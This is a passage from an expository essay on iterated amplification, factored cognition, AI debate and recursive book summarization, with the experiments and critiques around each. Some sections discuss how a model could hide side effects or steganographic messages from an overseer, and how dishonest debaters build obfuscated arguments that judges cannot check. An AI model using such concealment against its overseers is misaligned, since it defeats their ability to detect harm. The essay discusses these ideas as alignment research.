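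When Wei Dai asked what the worker should do instead, Christiano suggested presenting V as only a best guess and asking what to do in light of it. The helper then has a reason to check V with the user, and should also reject any plan that depends on stopping the user from interfering. Christiano said he didn't know exactly what an overseer has to do to stay corrigible. A worker in HCH therefore needs more than good intentions, because someone has to know which ways of splitting a task are dangerous.

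The helpers' incentives also matter. In the 2018 experiments, X was trained to match the team's answer to the question it was given, and it was not rewarded for any later effects of its answer. A helper that estimates construction costs for a new rail line would not be rewarded if the city built the line. If training did reward helpers for the final decision, they would have an incentive to bias their estimates, even if every human in the group were honest.

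Saunders described three ways to imagine the person inside HCH, each with a different reason why the group might be safe. In the simplest, an online platform hires Bob, who reads a question written in plain language, thinks briefly, and writes subquestions for other hired workers. This group might be safe because Bob means well, thinks like a human, and sends messages that other people can monitor.

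In another version, a lookup table replaces Bob as the "human" in HCH. A safety team led by Alice writes the table, which contains 100 million possible questions, the subquestions for each, and some simple code for combining the replies. Trust in the system then depends on the team's research, tests and proofs.

The remaining version uses Bob again, but Alice's team first writes him a manual on how to split questions corrigibly and studies how people like him use it. Bob then works as a compressed version of a lookup table that would be impossibly long to write out. A trained translator is similar, able to translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could list all the translations.

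Saunders thought the version with hired workers gave only an incomplete reason to expect safety. As the group grew, its members might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. He thought good preparation by Alice's team could prevent this. A commenter pointed out that the team would then have to find and solve the critical problems of reasoning before building the system. One attraction of learning from people had been that researchers wouldn't need to do that. Saunders partly agreed, but said Bob could still catch simple problems that a table would miss, such as a typo in a question.

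Even if every worker acts sensibly on what they can see, the system may still go wrong because nobody sees all of it. To correct such failures while the system is running, Ought suggested a command that turns the entire tree of questions and answers into data for workers to inspect. But no worker could read the whole tree, so the group would have to inspect it in pieces, and it might not be able to do that until it was already good at solving complex problems that way.

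### Does training lose anything essential?

Even if the group is trustworthy, the neural network that replaces it gives similar answers, possibly for different reasons. Yudkowsky thought imitation was the most interesting part of Christiano's proposal, because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy as that person. It would also avoid what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem, in which training a program to do X does not stop it from also doing a hidden Y. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out a cellphone signal.

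Yudkowsky argues that imitations will be imperfect in practice, and that their safety depends on the kind of imperfection. A copy of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent would probably still be safe. A copy that people merely can't tell apart from Christiano could still have unwanted behavior that they can't detect. Very good imitation may also require more ability than the original had. For example, it is harder to imitate the nineteenth-century Go master Shūsaku well enough to fool a scholar than to beat him. An AI that could imitate people closely enough would therefore already be powerful before anyone had a reason to trust it.

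Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said his approach doesn't rely on it. He hoped to ensure that imperfect models would fail by being less competent, without engaging in dangerous optimization. For this he needed two further tools. One is informed oversight, which would let an overseer tell when a model has chosen an answer to cause a harmful side effect. The overseer would be more capable than the model, since it includes several copies of it, and would also have some information about how the model reached its answer. For example, the model might share part of its network with a second model trained to explain its choices. The other would find situations in which a model is likely to behave badly, even if they are too rare to come up in ordinary training.

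Informed oversight is difficult because some faults are much easier to prove than their absence. Arbital's *Informed oversight* contrasts sudoku with steganography, which hides a message in something that looks innocent. A model that has solved a sudoku can show its solution, and anyone can check it. An overseer can prove that a picture contains a hidden message by extracting it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. Even an overseer with greater general ability can still miss a fault, because it has to know everything relevant that the model knows, and the model may have learned a pattern from its training data that the overseer never did.

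Christiano called both problems hard and wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". The solutions also can't add much slowdown, because he considered even a tenfold slowdown nearly fatal for a method that has to compete with methods with fewer safeguards. Nobody looked for hidden side effects in the 2018 experiments. Of the four premises, this one depends most on tools that did not exist when Christiano made the argument.

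### Do errors build up over rounds?

If each copy of a model has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and a single bad copy is enough to ruin the result, then a group of ten will fail about 10% of the time. If a new model learns to behave like this group, and ten copies of it form the next group, the failure rate rises to about 63%.

Christiano proposes to address this with reliability amplification, which combines several mostly reliable agents into a more reliable one. In the simplest version, three agents discuss a decision, each propose an action, and vote on the proposals. If the good agents can recognize one another's proposals, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of the three are bad. If each agent has a failure rate of ε, this happens with probability about 3ε². Replacing each of the ten copies in the group above with such a trio gives the group a failure rate of about 30ε². That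 is lower than ε whenever ε is below 1/30, so a 1% failure rate would fall to about 0.3% in one round and keep shrinking in later rounds.

Actual deliberation would be messier. Engineers who run the same calculation on three computers can take a majority vote because there is only one correct result, but three honest advisers may make three different, reasonable proposals. Christiano imagines a task with 99 good answers and one bad one, from which each agent picks at random. If the good agents can't agree, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. The agents also have to be about equally clever, because a malicious superintelligence would easily outmaneuver two well-meaning humans. Checking one another also takes time away from the task. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that the gains in reliability would outweigh the losses.

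The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, but copies of one model have the same weaknesses. Christiano pointed out that an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt ten, so he treated security as a separate problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a similar concern about AI-generated safety research. The mistakes in different outputs may be correlated, and a system may combine sound pieces into an unsound conclusion. Voting does not help much with correlated mistakes or with errors in how the pieces are combined.

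Christiano relied on corrigibility to address gradual drift, another way for a system to go wrong. An AI with a slightly distorted picture of people's preferences would normally pass the distortion on to any system it helped to build. A corrigible AI would want its successor to have people's real preferences, and it could know that its own picture of them needed improving. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano described a "broad basin of attraction" and compared a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who can drift a little to either side and still follow the right path, whereas a person on a balance beam would fall.

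*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that in the original version of corrigibility, nothing pulls a system toward corrigibility itself, and engineers only get further chances to improve the system's other properties. Another critic pointed out that training can correct deviations only if someone can detect them, and that the motives behind an action are especially hard to measure. Christiano accepted that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures of the learning process that produces it. He gave roughly even odds that corrigibility would prove to be a clean concept that researchers could specify in advance.

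The group also has no external check that would reveal drift. Yudkowsky imagined a network whose Go moves improve somewhat the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, runs it further from there, and repeats. If the original network would eventually have stopped improving, this procedure won't get past that level, and without scores from real games the developer can't tell. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believed that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

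### The safety features the argument relies on

Christiano's argument and his replies to critics rely on seven features of the system:

1. Human judgment at every node. A person, or a model trained to imitate that person's decisions, chooses how to split each question and how to combine the replies.
2. Restricted inputs. Each overseer sees only inputs from a set that people have been able to check for attacks.
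3. Redundancy against error. Several workers deal with the same decision, and their mistakes are independent enough for them to catch one another's.
4. Corrigible decompositions. The overseer avoids splits that set off a search for the best way to satisfy a fixed guess about what people want.
5. Training each node only on judgments of its own answer. No node gains anything by influencing what other nodes do with its answer.
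6. An overseer able to inspect the trained model. The overseer can find out why the model gave an answer, and can detect harmful side effects that the answer itself doesn't reveal.
7. No external reward. Only the overseer's judgment decides what counts as a good answer. A model then can't exploit a flawed outside measure such as revenue or a test score.

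## Factored cognition: can hard thinking be split into small independent tasks?

Iterated amplification is useful only if a group of limited workers can do hard thinking. Ought introduces this question with a thought experiment. In fifteen minutes with a computer, a person can look up facts, do calculations and answer many questions that need a little research. If they know nothing about supersymmetry, they probably can't learn enough in that time to explain what a theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like. Now suppose they can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is just as capable and motivated and also has fifteen minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. If every copy also has 100 assistants, 10,101 people each work for fifteen minutes, or about 2,500 hours in total. Another layer of assistants raises this to about 250,000 hours, more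 than a century of full-time work, with each person still working for only fifteen minutes.

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that a group could solve difficult problems even if each member does a small, mostly independent task without knowing the big picture. It is a claim about tasks, whereas iterated amplification is a way to train a model. People can test the hypothesis without machine learning by dividing work among themselves.

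In a 2018 talk, Ought described how to keep the tasks separate. Each person gets a workspace with a single question, where they can take notes, ask subquestions or reply. They see nothing of other workspaces except the replies to their own subquestions. If each person also has only a short time, they can't build up an understanding that isn't written down. Everything that contributes to the answer is then on record, and a model can learn to imitate it.

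A group like this can run any program, so Ought's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller argued that if it fails at a problem, it must be unable to put the right program together from short pieces of work. Multiplication is easy to split into such pieces, but understanding a language that none of the workers speak is much harder to split. The group might have to work out what a sentence means from the meanings of all possible pairs of its phrases, and designing that procedure is harder than understanding the sentence.

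Stuhlmüller's hardest case was an exercise from the middle of a math textbook. Someone who has read that far has solved many simpler exercises and picked up concepts and hunches along the way. A group of newcomers with fifteen minutes each would have to put that knowledge into writing, and he wasn't sure how they could. But he thought the group should use some of its effort to look for a good approach before anyone tried to carry one out.

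### A programming relay

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber and Ought tested a simple version of the idea on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that people solve by writing programs. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed over the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen them. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

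That is a poor result, but it doesn't show that the puzzles can't be split. The 48 hours average only 72 minutes per puzzle, and 15 of the 40 attempts involved five players or fewer, so many attempts ended before one person working alone would have finished. The organizers concluded only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient than people working alone.

In the longest failed attempt, 41 people worked on the same program in turn, and a one-line bug survived to the end, probably because ten-minute turns were too short to find it. One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. These most productive turns were also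 the closest to factored cognition. The relay as a whole was a weak test of factored cognition, because everyone could see everything and no one had to split the work.

### Judging arguments about film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a later Ought experiment in which people did work in isolation from one another, but checked arguments instead of solving problems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then used subclaims and short quotes to build a case for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert added quotes that undermined the case. The judges never saw the review, and each looked at one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown.

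At least four people judged each step. The researchers combined their estimates and accepted a claim only if every step passed. They collected 2,722 judgments and analyzed arguments about 49 reviews. The full arguments had about four steps on average.

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 2 | 8% | 55% |
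| The claim and quotes | 9 of 11 | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes, in separate steps | 10 of 11 | 42% | 69% |

The evidence clearly helped, because people who saw only the claim were guessing. It is less clear that splitting the argument helped, because the difference between the last two rows is too small to support a conclusion, and some judges in the last row could also read slightly more text. The researchers chose each row's rule for combining estimates after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, only 60% of the accepted claims in the full arguments were true. The claims also favored the method, because Ought's staff wrote them and had instructions to choose claims that suited this kind of argument.

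Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the critic called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers. The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, but no short quote did. In other cases, the experts couldn't support a true claim because the evidence was too spread out. A paragraph could make it obvious that the critic liked the film even though no single sentence conveyed much. Language models later lost context in a similar way when they summarized books in pieces.

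### How errors multiply

Ought's rule that every step must pass is a strict one, and it becomes stricter as arguments get longer. If a task has n necessary steps and each goes right with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability that the whole task goes right = pⁿ

With 200 steps and 99% reliability, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Voting helps a great deal. If three independent workers attempt each step and the majority answer counts, a step goes right with probability

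p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.99, this is about 99.97%, and the chance of getting all 200 steps right is about 94%. With five workers per step, that chance rises to 99.8%. Researchers have since used this kind of voting with language models to solve a puzzle of more than a million steps.

The calculation no longer holds when workers make the same errors. Suppose that half of the 1% error rate comes from steps that every worker gets wrong in the same way. Voting removes almost all the other errors but can't remove these, so the chance of getting through 200 steps is about 36%, and adding more voters can't raise it above 37%. If all the errors are shared, the chance stays at 13% however many workers vote.

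In the film-review experiment, judges shared many of their errors. The researchers examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted under a rule requiring roughly three-quarters of them to find each step more likely valid than not. In eight of the nine cases, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. They did not show that the political statement was the reason, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A majority vote would also have accepted this argument. The rule that worked best on the full arguments in effect gave the most doubtful judge a veto.

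Steps can also become harder as a task grows. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, work out expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 one operation at a time. It got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. Splitting the problem helped at every level, since the model got only 15%, 4% and 2% right when it had to answer directly. But the scores for two and three levels were lower than the 44% and 29% expected if each level had the same 66% chance of success, because the model made more mistakes per step in longer expressions and more often lost track of the brackets.

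### Why Wentworth expects splitting to fail

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that such experiments were hardly necessary, because anyone who has worked at a large company has seen how they turn out. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. He called his argument an uncharitable rant that expressed his intuitions rather than his considered view.

In Wentworth's experience, most people in bureaucracies mean well, so filling one with well-meaning copies of the same person won't fix it. He thinks the problem is a shortage of good interfaces, meaning ways of dividing a problem so that the people working on each part need to know little about the others. Some problems can be divided this way, as assembly lines show. But a general plan for solving hard problems by splitting them can fail if nobody knows how to split one essential part.

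One of his examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also an expert in contract law would usually get a better contract than the two of them together. People have had good reasons to solve this problem for centuries and still haven't. Similarly, a commenter who had worked on hardware teams said that the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm, which nobody would have noticed if the laser specialist had known only about lasers.

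Wentworth also thinks that some judgments can't be delegated. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a fraud probably can't pick out a helper who can, so hiring more helpers won't solve the problem. A large tree of workers could make it worse, because each worker decides which replies to use, and an especially persuasive message can reach the top whether or not it is true.

Wei Dai replied that economists trace most of the inefficiency of organizations to conflicts of interest, which copies of one person would mostly not have. Wentworth answered that coordination is hard even when people agree on their goals, because nobody knows the downsides of everyone else's choices. Another commenter supported him with an example from the pandemic, in which the members of a shared house trusted one another to be honest but spent hours every week negotiating what each was allowed to do. They solved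 this by paying the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted before the relay began that it would go badly and that one puzzle would take more than fifty times as long as it would take him alone. He was nevertheless more hopeful about amplification, because a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, while developers could teach one model an elaborate way of working together and then copy it. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the plan depends on such procedures, researchers should be testing them on people now.

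Shah also pointed out that in amplification, the group only has to do somewhat better than one copy of the current model, and a larger group somewhat better again. Amplification can therefore tolerate much more inefficiency than a company, which would go bankrupt if it needed fifty people to do one person's job. If each worker asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of training approximate a group of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, so small gains could add up to a large improvement.

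This is a good response to the charge of inefficiency, so the relay's slow progress is only weak evidence against amplification. But it doesn't answer Wentworth's point about judgment. If the workers can't recognize which of two replies is better, the group won't improve however long it works. Small gains on easy questions also don't guarantee gains on harder ones.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

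Experiments on debate found a precise version of this difficulty. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported trials in which people argued for opposing answers to physics problems before judges who knew less physics. In each round, the debaters broke their arguments into smaller claims and focused on one. This was meant to let an honest debater lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument without the judge having to read all of it.

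Dishonest debaters got around this by building arguments in which something had to be wrong but neither side could tell where. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, and illustrate them with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. Fast tests prove that these factors exist without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick a number X and claim separately that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would need to know something about the factors to say which. The dishonest debater can then split each range again, and by the end almost every claim about a small range is true.

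The same can be done in ordinary logic. Let F be the false statement to defend, and let A, B and C be statements that are each 50% likely to be true. Write A ⇒ F for "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. The dishonest debater argues for F by claiming A and A ⇒ F, and then defends these with four claims:

B ⇒ A

(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

(C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

If A, B and C are independent, exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After twenty rounds there are about a million claims, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

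Judges can't reject every long argument with many necessary steps, because honest arguments can look the same. In two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the debaters had made between 20 and 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. An experienced physicist may sense that an argument takes a strange route, but this sense comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

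Barnes explained in a comment that amplification has the same problem when a worker asks subquestions that the model can't answer. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose a worker wants to know whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors and asks a million helpers to consider a small range each. Every helper can sensibly reply that its range almost certainly contains none. If the worker treats those replies as certain, the group will get the wrong answer. Asking three helpers about each range won't help, since all three have the same reason to say no. The worker could use a fast primality test instead, but would need to know that this was the better way to split the question.

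### A debate about probabilities

A possible solution is to let the honest debater win without finding the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, states whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits it in turn. A human judge decides whether the last subclaim is true. Alice earns points if Bob's estimates turn out to be inconsistent or wrong and she predicted the direction of the error.

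Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one must be false and give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats this at the next level, his estimate is off by about one point. She gains very little, because she can't locate Bob's error any better than he can locate hers.

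Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always keep Alice's gain from false arguments small, on average over the questions, with computing effort comparable to hers. The proof guarantees comparable effort only when each claim is split into a few parts, because its bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

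Alice also has to be able to win when she is right, and for this her argument must be stable. Suppose that each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being changed from the true one. A split is ρ-stable if

probability that the overall answer changes ≤ ρ × ε

however the changes are distributed among the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning the majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of those favorable studies, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 200 necessary steps, ρ is 200. One error at a random place in the chain gives each step only a 1-in-200 chance of being wrong, but it always ruins the conclusion. This is the same weakness that gives a chain of 99%-reliable steps a 13% chance of success.

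If Alice has only unstable arguments, the method rejects her claim even when it is true and she can answer every subquestion correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these rejections because the method can't distinguish an unstable argument from an obfuscated one. Stability also affects how much training is needed. The number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of levels of splitting. With five levels, this is about a thousand debates if ρ is 4 and over 300 billion if ρ is 200.

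These results are purely theoretical. Three of the researchers found an error in the main theorem of the first version and corrected it in a July 2026 revision by changing the definition of stability. The method also depends on Bob, an opponent who gains by doubting the group's answers. Iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues tested it, has no such opponent.

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence will often have them, while a mathematical proof usually depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use debate for the less exact claims.

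## Recursive book summarization

Of the later practices, recursive book summarization descends most clearly from iterated amplification. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize short passages, then to summarize the summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Christiano and Jan Leike managed the OpenAI team that did this. Wu and colleagues write that the 2018 paper directly inspired them, and they describe their method as "a specific instantiation of iterated amplification", except that a fixed program splits the task and training starts from the smallest pieces instead of using the entire tree. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) calls the project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques.

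Splitting each book into parts dealt with two problems. People can't judge a summary of a book without reading the book, which took OpenAI's labelers over 12 hours on average. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, so it couldn't process a whole book at once.

### From passages to a whole book

A program cuts the text into passages of around 600 tokens, preferably at line breaks. An average book yields about 200 passages, which are the leaves of the tree, and the model summarizes each in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 consecutive summaries at a time, and the model summarizes each group in at most 192 tokens. That leaves about 20 summaries for the whole book. The program joins up to eight of these at a time for the next level, and most books need one more step after that. The final summary has at most 384 tokens, so the four steps shorten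 the book by a factor of roughly 300.

A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense without what came before, so the model's input also includes earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as will fit. For pages 5 and 6, for example, the input is those pages plus the model's summaries of pages 1 to 4. This relaxes the rule in Ought's version of factored cognition that workers see none of one another's work except replies to their own questions. The extra context comes only from earlier in the book, so the model summarizes each passage without information about later events.

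Every node involves much the same task of condensing a text. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for the bottom two levels, but a single model for all levels worked better.

### Feedback on one node at a time

Wu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate summaries that labelers wrote for individual nodes. Labelers then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and these comparisons were used to train the model further through RLHF, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The researchers repeated the comparisons and training many times.

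The method amplifies labelers by giving them, at nodes above the leaves, summaries written by the best existing model. With a dozen of these summaries, a labeler could summarize about 7,000 tokens of a novel, or judge someone else's summary, without reading the passage itself. Reading and summarizing a whole book took over 50 times as long as labeling a single node, so the labeling time for 100,000 written summaries and comparisons would have produced at most 2,000 whole-book summaries.

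Above the leaves, the book model corresponds to H' in the 2018 experiments rather than to X, because it always receives the lower-level summaries and never learns to summarize without them.

Reinforcement learning treated each node as its own episode, so the model's reward for summarizing a passage depended only on that summary, not on what later nodes did with it. This is one of the safety features that Christiano's argument relies on. It also meant that the model was not rewarded for keeping a small detail that turned out to matter 200 pages later.

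Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model was given. Above the leaves, that text consists of other summaries, so if a leaf summary contains a mistake and the summary above it repeats the mistake, the labeler will count it as accurate.

Wu and colleagues began training on the leaves at the start of each book, since the higher nodes are useless until the summaries below them are passable. They then added the first node above those leaves, and later used nodes from the whole tree. Each round of training changed the summaries that the higher nodes received, so the inputs there kept differing from those the model had trained on.

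### What readers of the whole books thought

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book and wrote their own summaries. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. On average, though, the model did much worse than people. Its summaries often read like lists of events. Labelers complained most that the summaries confused characters, attributing actions to the wrong person and misdescribing relationships. Many summaries also missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

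Whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single level of the tree. A labeler at one node sees only the mistakes made there, but someone who has read the book sees all the mistakes accumulated up the tree. Good ratings at every node therefore didn't guarantee a good summary of the book, but they were still useful for comparing models. Node ratings showed that the last version of the largest model was worse than an earlier one, and readers of whole books later confirmed it.

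### Lost context and the upper levels of the tree

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was summarizing only the passage and wrote that she was asked for "her hand in marriage". The next node up receives only the summary, and a marriage proposal is plausible in a Jane Austen novel, so the error is hard to detect there.

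Information can also be lost when no node makes a mistake. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only when the detective explains it. Love or resentment may build through incidents that are each too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a main theme of the book. The experts in Ought's film-review experiment had the same trouble with evidence spread thinly over a review.

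The model could sometimes fill gaps from memory, because GPT-3 had been trained on a lot of text about famous books. When Wu and colleagues gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort. This knowledge could also cause errors. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters from the original trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. A language model that sees only one passage is therefore less isolated than workers are meant to be in factored cognition.

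More training at the upper levels of the tree brought no gain, although it might have been expected to help with errors that build up. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the single node above them did about as well on whole books as models trained on nodes from the full tree. Wu and colleagues suggest that the feedback was worse higher up, since labelers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Another possible reason is that leaves made up only about a third of the practice tasks in full-tree training, although they are about nine-tenths of a real tree. Neither reason explains well why the last full-tree model got worse at every level, and the researchers could not rule out a bug or chance.

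The project showed that assisted labeling can work one level above the leaves, and that the resulting model can then handle the higher levels by itself. It did not show that people's feedback on the higher levels improves the model, which is disappointing for iterated amplification because people depend most on the model's help at those levels.

### What the project left out

The book summarization model never learned how to split a task. Wu and colleagues describe a general version in which the model either answers a task or generates one simpler subtask. After receiving the subtask's result, it makes the same choice again, so later questions can depend on earlier answers. For example, someone writing a report on climate change could first ask for the most promising interventions and then ask how effective one of them is.

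The book program cuts the text without regard to its content. Moving the boundaries between passages at random was enough to change the final summaries significantly. A learned method of splitting could instead return to an early chapter of a mystery after the murderer is revealed. Wu and colleagues thought this might ease some of the problems but not all, since the method would still have to pick up seemingly trivial details wherever they occur.

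A small trial suggests that recursive summarization is better at answering a question about a book when the model is given the question in advance. The researchers reran the tree with the question added at every node and asked for an answer or any relevant information. By their own assessment, 29 of 100 sampled questions could be answered correctly from the result, compared with 10 from ordinary summaries. This method requires rerunning the whole tree for every question.

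Wu and colleagues also considered letting labelers consult the original text. At each node, the labeler would judge a summary of that part of the book, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. A labeler who doubted a detail in those summaries, such as a marriage proposal, could check it in the book. The researchers found this appealing, but the extra text would not fit in their models' context windows, and the change would have complicated both the software and the labelers' work.

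Finally, "Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" did not distill the tree into a single model that maps a book directly to a summary. That would have required a model able to read a whole book, and it would have saved little computation, since most of the computation happens at the leaves. Because the tree is kept, a person can often trace a claim in the final summary down through the levels to the passage it came from.

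### The tree without the training

Later researchers kept the tree structure but stopped using human feedback. *BooookScore* (2023) compares two ways to summarize books with existing language models through prompting alone. One is Wu and colleagues' procedure, now usually called hierarchical merging. The other keeps a single running summary and updates it after each passage. Merging gave more coherent summaries but could lose detail. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still uses both methods for books that exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Both methods are decomposition pipelines, programs that split a task into separate model calls and combine the answers. Neither trains the model on the results, so there is no loop of amplification and distillation.

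In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) found a partial remedy for lost context. They credit the tree to Wu and colleagues, and warn that repeated merging can amplify a model's fabrications. In their best method, each merging step receives sentences from the original text alongside the summaries. Wu and colleagues had considered a similar option for labelers, but here the model does the checking. On 194 recent books, the method raised the larger of their two models' score for factual agreement with expert summaries from 42.2 to 45.6 out of 100. Replacing the summaries with original sentences lowered the score to 23.5, because the resulting summaries focused on side details such as casual dialogue.

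### Models that can read the whole book

Many models can now take in a whole novel, so splitting is no longer necessary for most books. Whether it still helps depends on which causes more errors, cutting up the text or reading so much of it at once. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the share of the ideal score that a pipeline achieves as a product:

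share achieved = S × C × W

S is the share of the ideal score still achievable if every worker takes perfect notes on its own piece and the best available model combines them. C compares the actual combiner with that best one, and W measures the loss from mistakes in the workers' notes. If each factor is 0.9, the pipeline achieves about 73% of the ideal score. The marriage proposal is a loss in S, because even a perfect worker could not have known from the passage alone that the question was about a dance.

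A single model that reads the whole text avoids the losses from splitting and combining, but it makes more errors as the text gets longer. Xu and colleagues measure losses as the negative logarithm of the share achieved. They prove that if the single model's losses grow faster than the length of the text, while those of a pipeline that splits the text grow at most in proportion, splitting must do better beyond some length. In their experiments on texts of 128,000 tokens, splitting helped with summarization and question answering, but it failed on a task that involved identifying characters from dialogue, because the clues were too widely scattered. Letting neighboring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made little difference.

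Better instructions for the workers did help. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. If each worker returns only the second-smallest number in its own piece, the answer may be lost. Xu and colleagues used a model as a planner, which changed the instruction so that each worker returned its two smallest numbers. This is a modest form of learned decomposition, because the planner chose the pieces and wrote the instructions, and could revise them after seeing which test cases went wrong.

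Two other comparisons from 2025 favor splitting, though neither is quite fair to reading the whole book at once. In Ou and Lapata's experiments, ordinary merging scored 42.2 and a single reading scored 35.2, but the single reading cut off everything beyond 128,000 tokens, and the average book had 133,000. In *NexusSum*, Kim and Kim (2025) describe a pipeline that rewrites dialogue as prose, summarizes each piece and then compresses the result to a target length. They report that it scored 70.7 on 17 books, compared with 46.4 for the same model reading each book in one go. However, they took the 46.4 from an earlier study, and the score measures how closely a summary resembles a reference summary, so it doesn't directly show which method is more accurate.

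Newer models still have trouble with whole books. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory. The models also served as judges, and they usually rated the summaries from the full text as more complete. But for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* they often preferred the summaries from memory, a sign that the models weren't making good use of the text.

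In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) analyzed nine models' summaries of 150 novels by matching each sentence to the chapters it described. GPT 5.4's summaries skipped 17% of chapters on average, compared with 22% for the human-written summaries on Wikipedia. But most of the models gave too much weight to endings, especially larger models and when models had the full text. Wu and colleagues' model had instead favored the beginning. Neither of the 2026 studies tested the same models on books cut into pieces, so it remains unclear whether splitting would still improve their summaries.

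### Judging a summary still takes a reader

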